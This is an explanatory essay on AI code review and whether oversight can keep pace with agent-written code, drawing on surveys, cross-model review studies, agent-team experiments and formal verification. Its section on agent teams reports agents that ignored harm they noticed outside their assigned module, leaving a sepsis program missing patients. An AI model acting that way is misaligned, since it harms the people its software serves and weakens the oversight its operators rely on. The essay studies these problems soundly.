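Many organisations already rely on AI reviewers. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, released the results in its AI Code Review Report. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said each developer opens at least 25% more pull requests than before they adopted AI tools, and 67% said pull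 requests have grown.

In the same survey, 82% of respondents said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes the tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system.

Nearly three quarters of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This removes false alarms, as it did in the CriticGPT experiment, but it doesn't catch faults that the tool missed.

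CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies see review as a bottleneck. The survey also collected people's impressions and did not measure how much the reviewers understood. It is still useful evidence that many people approve code without feeling sure how it fits into the system.

Developers reviewing a colleague's code can ask why a change looks odd, and they learn over time what that colleague tends to get wrong. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) argues that a model's explanation for a change may be invented, and that the model's strengths and weaknesses are too uneven to learn in the same way. These problems probably matter most for changes across many files, where the reason for an edit is often in a file the reviewer hasn't opened.

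### Do writers and reviewers share blind spots?

If the same model writes and reviews the code, the misunderstanding that caused a bug could also make the model miss it in review. There is some evidence that using a different model as the reviewer helps, but the reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared two reviews by the same model with reviews by two different models. The test used 30 short pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 43% of the 150 errors between them, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%.

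But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could easily be chance. So the gain over two Opus reviews may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. On the code modules alone, Opus had the highest F1 score, 41% against 37% for GPT-5.4, though Song didn't test whether that difference was more than chance.

The two models' misses also overlapped. In the mixed pair, Opus found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96 errors between them, but they found 85.

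These figures are little help in judging the most worrying kind of blind spot, where a model misses mistakes that came from its own misunderstanding. According to Song's logs, Opus planted these errors on purpose. The records of the Opus reviews also contain no raw output, so nobody can check them fully.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that models actually made. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions and returned a final version of each, without being able to run any code. The table shows the share of final versions that passed the tests.

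| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 wrong solutions, so a model can often correct its own mistakes on a second look. Claude fixed 26 of the same 33. Only ten of Claude's own solutions failed, and each model fixed three of them. GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of Claude's working solutions, so its review lowered Claude's score.

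Claude did slightly better by writing the solutions itself (91.4%) than by reviewing GPT-5.5's (89.7%). In this test, a good reviewer could solve the problem again. That isn't practical for a codebase of a million lines, so these results are a weak guide to which pairing would work best there.

Better models may also make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Song, compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models made more similar errors. Some agreement would happen by chance, and multiple-choice questions are very different from code. But if the pattern holds for code, checking one model's work with another will become less useful as models improve.

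### When no agent is responsible for the whole

A team of agents can also fail because each one looks after only its own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a manager split the work among eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on this data, so the agents had to choose what to give up.

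The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points with Opus 4.7, and at most about five points with two less capable models. However, more capable models don't always have larger gaps. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

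In the sepsis task, the teams were less likely to run the assembled program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. An agent that would have dealt with a problem when working alone ignored it in a team because the problem was outside its assigned module.

Adding review didn't reliably help, whether separate reviewers, other coders, or the manager did it. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either, nor did telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the system.

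The most reliable remedy was to appoint one coder as safety lead and have the manager write a document setting out what the whole system had to achieve. The safety lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. The table shows each arrangement's gain over the ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points averaged over the models. The last column estimates how much of that gain remains after accounting for whether agents tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

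| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| One agent alone | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The lead seems to have helped mainly by getting the team to test and repair the whole program. The document helped too, probably by making the coders more cautious in their own modules. The gain from the group chat could be due to chance.

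The explanation is less certain than the gains. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled who had tested, noticed and fixed what from the transcripts, and it knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the recommender task. All the agents were Claude models, and the tasks measured how they balanced two goals, not how many bugs they found. Still, failing to run the assembled program would also let integration bugs through.

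Giving one agent or person responsibility for the whole codebase therefore makes sense, but the lead must be able to check all of it, and a large codebase has far more than eight modules. Companies also may not have decided who has this responsibility. When LeadDev asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automatic system merges it, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it.

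### Smaller changes and better-equipped reviewers

The simplest remedy is to split a large change into smaller ones, so that a reviewer can follow every line. CodeReviewBench found that AI review tools do much better on short pull requests, but it compared different pull requests, so it doesn't show that splitting one large change into ten would reveal more of its bugs.

Splitting work across pull requests can even make an integration fault harder to see. In the shop, one pull request might add the cache, and another might add a January sale that writes new prices straight to the database. Both are short and sensible. A reviewer can see the fault only by considering them together, but the first change is no longer in the diff when the second is reviewed.

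Reviewers can also save time by concentrating on risky changes. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that an engineer who owns the area should review changes to payments, access rules, database structure and shared interfaces. Most of CodeRabbit's own low-risk changes go out without human review. This approach depends on recognising risky changes in advance. The two-line change to `days_late` would look harmless to anyone who didn't know that the reminders used negative numbers. In LeadDev's survey, 68% of respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look.

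A reviewer that can search the repository can look up the callers of `days_late` and find the reminders. If it can also run the code, it can return a book early and see what happens. Running the code could have prevented some of the damage in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-5.5 replaced working solutions with broken ones that it had no way to test. Access alone isn't enough, though, because agents may not use it. Those in CRBugBench could run code but rarely did.

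### Tests across module boundaries

Tests of the assembled program can find faults that no reviewer thought to look for. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, relied on such tests in an early 2026 project described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Over two weeks, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. Carlini worked mostly on tests and feedback meant to let the agents direct their own work.

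The agents got stuck when they tried to compile Linux, the operating system. Linux either started or it didn't, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, a compiler known to work, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, and the script could narrow it down by switching some of them back to GCC. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

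Some bugs remained even after every file worked on its own, because certain pairs of files failed only when the new compiler had compiled both. Testing every pair would take far too long, since 1,000 files form 499,500 pairs. Carlini instead used delta debugging, which repeatedly tests smaller groups from a failing set until only the files needed to cause the failure are left.

The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. But as it approached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could manage, new features and fixes often broke features that had worked. Carlini added automatic tests to block such changes, which reduced the damage but didn't make the agents better at avoiding these mistakes.

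This method works best when a trusted program already does the same job. A company with a new billing system has no equivalent of GCC to compare it with, so someone has to decide what the right bills are. The team can still test how parts of the system work together by running common tasks from start to finish, such as buying an item, changing its price and buying it again, but those tests cover only the sequences the team chose.

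### Written invariants

A team can also record its invariants, such as the shop's rule about cached prices, in the repository. People and agents can then read them before changing anything, and a reviewer can check each pull request against them.

There is some evidence that writing down the requirements changes what agents do. In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, the safety document added 15 percentage points to the share of sepsis cases caught, even without a safety lead. But it didn't make the agents more likely to test the assembled program, so a team still needs someone to check that the program meets the requirements.

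Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* includes a more encouraging story from Cognition, a customer. It reports that Claude Fable 5 began a migration that earlier models had failed at, first stating which invariants it would preserve and then preserving them. This is a single example from a company promoting its model, and it includes no measurements.

Somebody also has to think of the right rules. On DafnyCOMP, models rarely wrote contracts good enough for a verifier to check a whole program. A list of invariants can become outdated as a project changes, and an agent that follows an old rule may introduce a bug.

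### What a proof settles

With formal proof, a computer checks the code instead of relying on a reviewer's judgement. Programmers write a specification of what the code must do, as with Dafny's contracts, and a proof checker accepts the code only with a valid proof that it always meets the specification.

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can take a specification and write both the code and a proof that the code meets it, a task the paper calls vericoding. Nine models each had at least five attempts at every task and received the proof checker's error messages between attempts.

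| Language | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The languages had different mixes of tasks, so the table doesn't measure exactly how much harder one language is than another. Most tasks required a single function, and a typical solution needed fewer than 100 lines. Longer solutions failed more often, so these results don't show that the models of 2025 could verify a large codebase.

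Computers can now check AI-written proofs that are millions of lines long. In August 2026, Claude agents finished the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

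A second team later proved the same theorem faster. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes how 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, took 28.7 hours to produce a proof one seventh the length of the first. They started with 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the proof, and 47 results from the first proof. Each agent worked on its own copy of the project, used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes, and submitted its work to a common version, where an automatic grader checked it.

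Lean catches mismatches between the agents' work. Suppose one agent proves a result that holds only when n is an odd prime, and another agent tries to use it for n = 4. Lean requires a proof that 4 is an odd prime, and none exists, so it rejects the second agent's work. The same check applies wherever one result relies on another, so nobody has to read 13 million lines to find out whether the results fit together.

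A person still has to check what the proof assumes. Lean users can mark a gap with the word `sorry` and fill it in later, and they can add new axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the first proof has no such gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Lean can reject a wrong step, but it can't stop two agents from proving the same thing or coordinate what they do next. Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They recovered when they moved to a platform that recorded which statements depended on which others and which were ready to prove.

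### Proving the right statement

A Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is relatively easy for people to check because the theorem's statement fits on one line and mathematicians have agreed on it for centuries. A person can read the statement and the few definitions behind it, then rely on Lean to check the rest. An online shop has no such single statement. Its specification would have to cover prices, refunds, delivery, access to customers' data and much else.

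A program can be proved to meet its specification and still be useless if the specification leaves something out. Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The programmers also need to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

The same can happen with a whole program. If the shop's specification never mentions the cache, every function can satisfy its own contract while customers still see old prices. If the specification also required that "the displayed price equals the price in the database", the proof would have to account for the cache, whichever functions use it. A successful proof would show that the parts together meet that requirement. It would not cover requirements that nobody wrote down, and it would assume that outside systems, such as the database,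 behave as described.

Bursuc and colleagues found such gaps in roughly a quarter of the successful solutions they inspected, a random sample of five for each language and source of tasks. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original. In these cases, the model had proved something other than what people had intended. Models had translated many of the specifications from one language to another, so careful human authors might do better.

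With a proof that code meets its specification, reviewers can check the specification instead of the code. This can save a lot of reading, especially where the requirements are short and stable, as in cryptography or access control. It saves less where the requirements are long, change often, or depend on taste.

### Can review keep up with the code?

Some people expect stronger agents to make reviewing a whole codebase routine. McAleese and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI critics would keep improving while human intelligence would not, and AI reviewers have improved quickly. An agent can also check every caller of a function each time it changes, which few people have the patience to do. The proof of Fermat's theorem shows that 1,000 agents can build on each other's work when a reliable checker verifies it.

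Others expect code to grow faster than anyone can check it. Gill says people skim large pull requests because nobody can read them line by line and still do the rest of their job. In LeadDev's survey, 38% said review cycles had slowed since they adopted AI, and 25% said they had sped up. Carlini, who once tested companies' software for security holes, worries that programmers may release software they have never personally verified.

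Part of this disagreement depends on whether review is improving faster than the number of bugs is growing. The number of bugs that get past review is the number written multiplied by the share that reviewers miss. On CRBugBench, the share missed by the best model fell from 52% in February 2026 to 28% in July. At those rates, fewer bugs would get through in July only if the number written was less than about 1.9 times the number in February.

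Stronger models may write fewer bugs per thousand lines, but the bugs they do write may be harder to find, because a good writer removes the obvious ones first. The remaining bugs would then be more like those that the diff doesn't reveal, which agents catch less often. A larger program also has more places where two parts can conflict. Doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, although in a well-designed program most of those pairs never interact.

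Using teams of agents to check code adds another uncertainty. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle to coordinate as equals. It also warns that harmless quirks in single agents might combine to produce unwanted system-wide results. If so, better scores for individual reviewers won't be enough to show that a team of them can oversee a large codebase.

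Companies could find out which side is right about their own code by counting the bugs that reach their users, but only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations do this.
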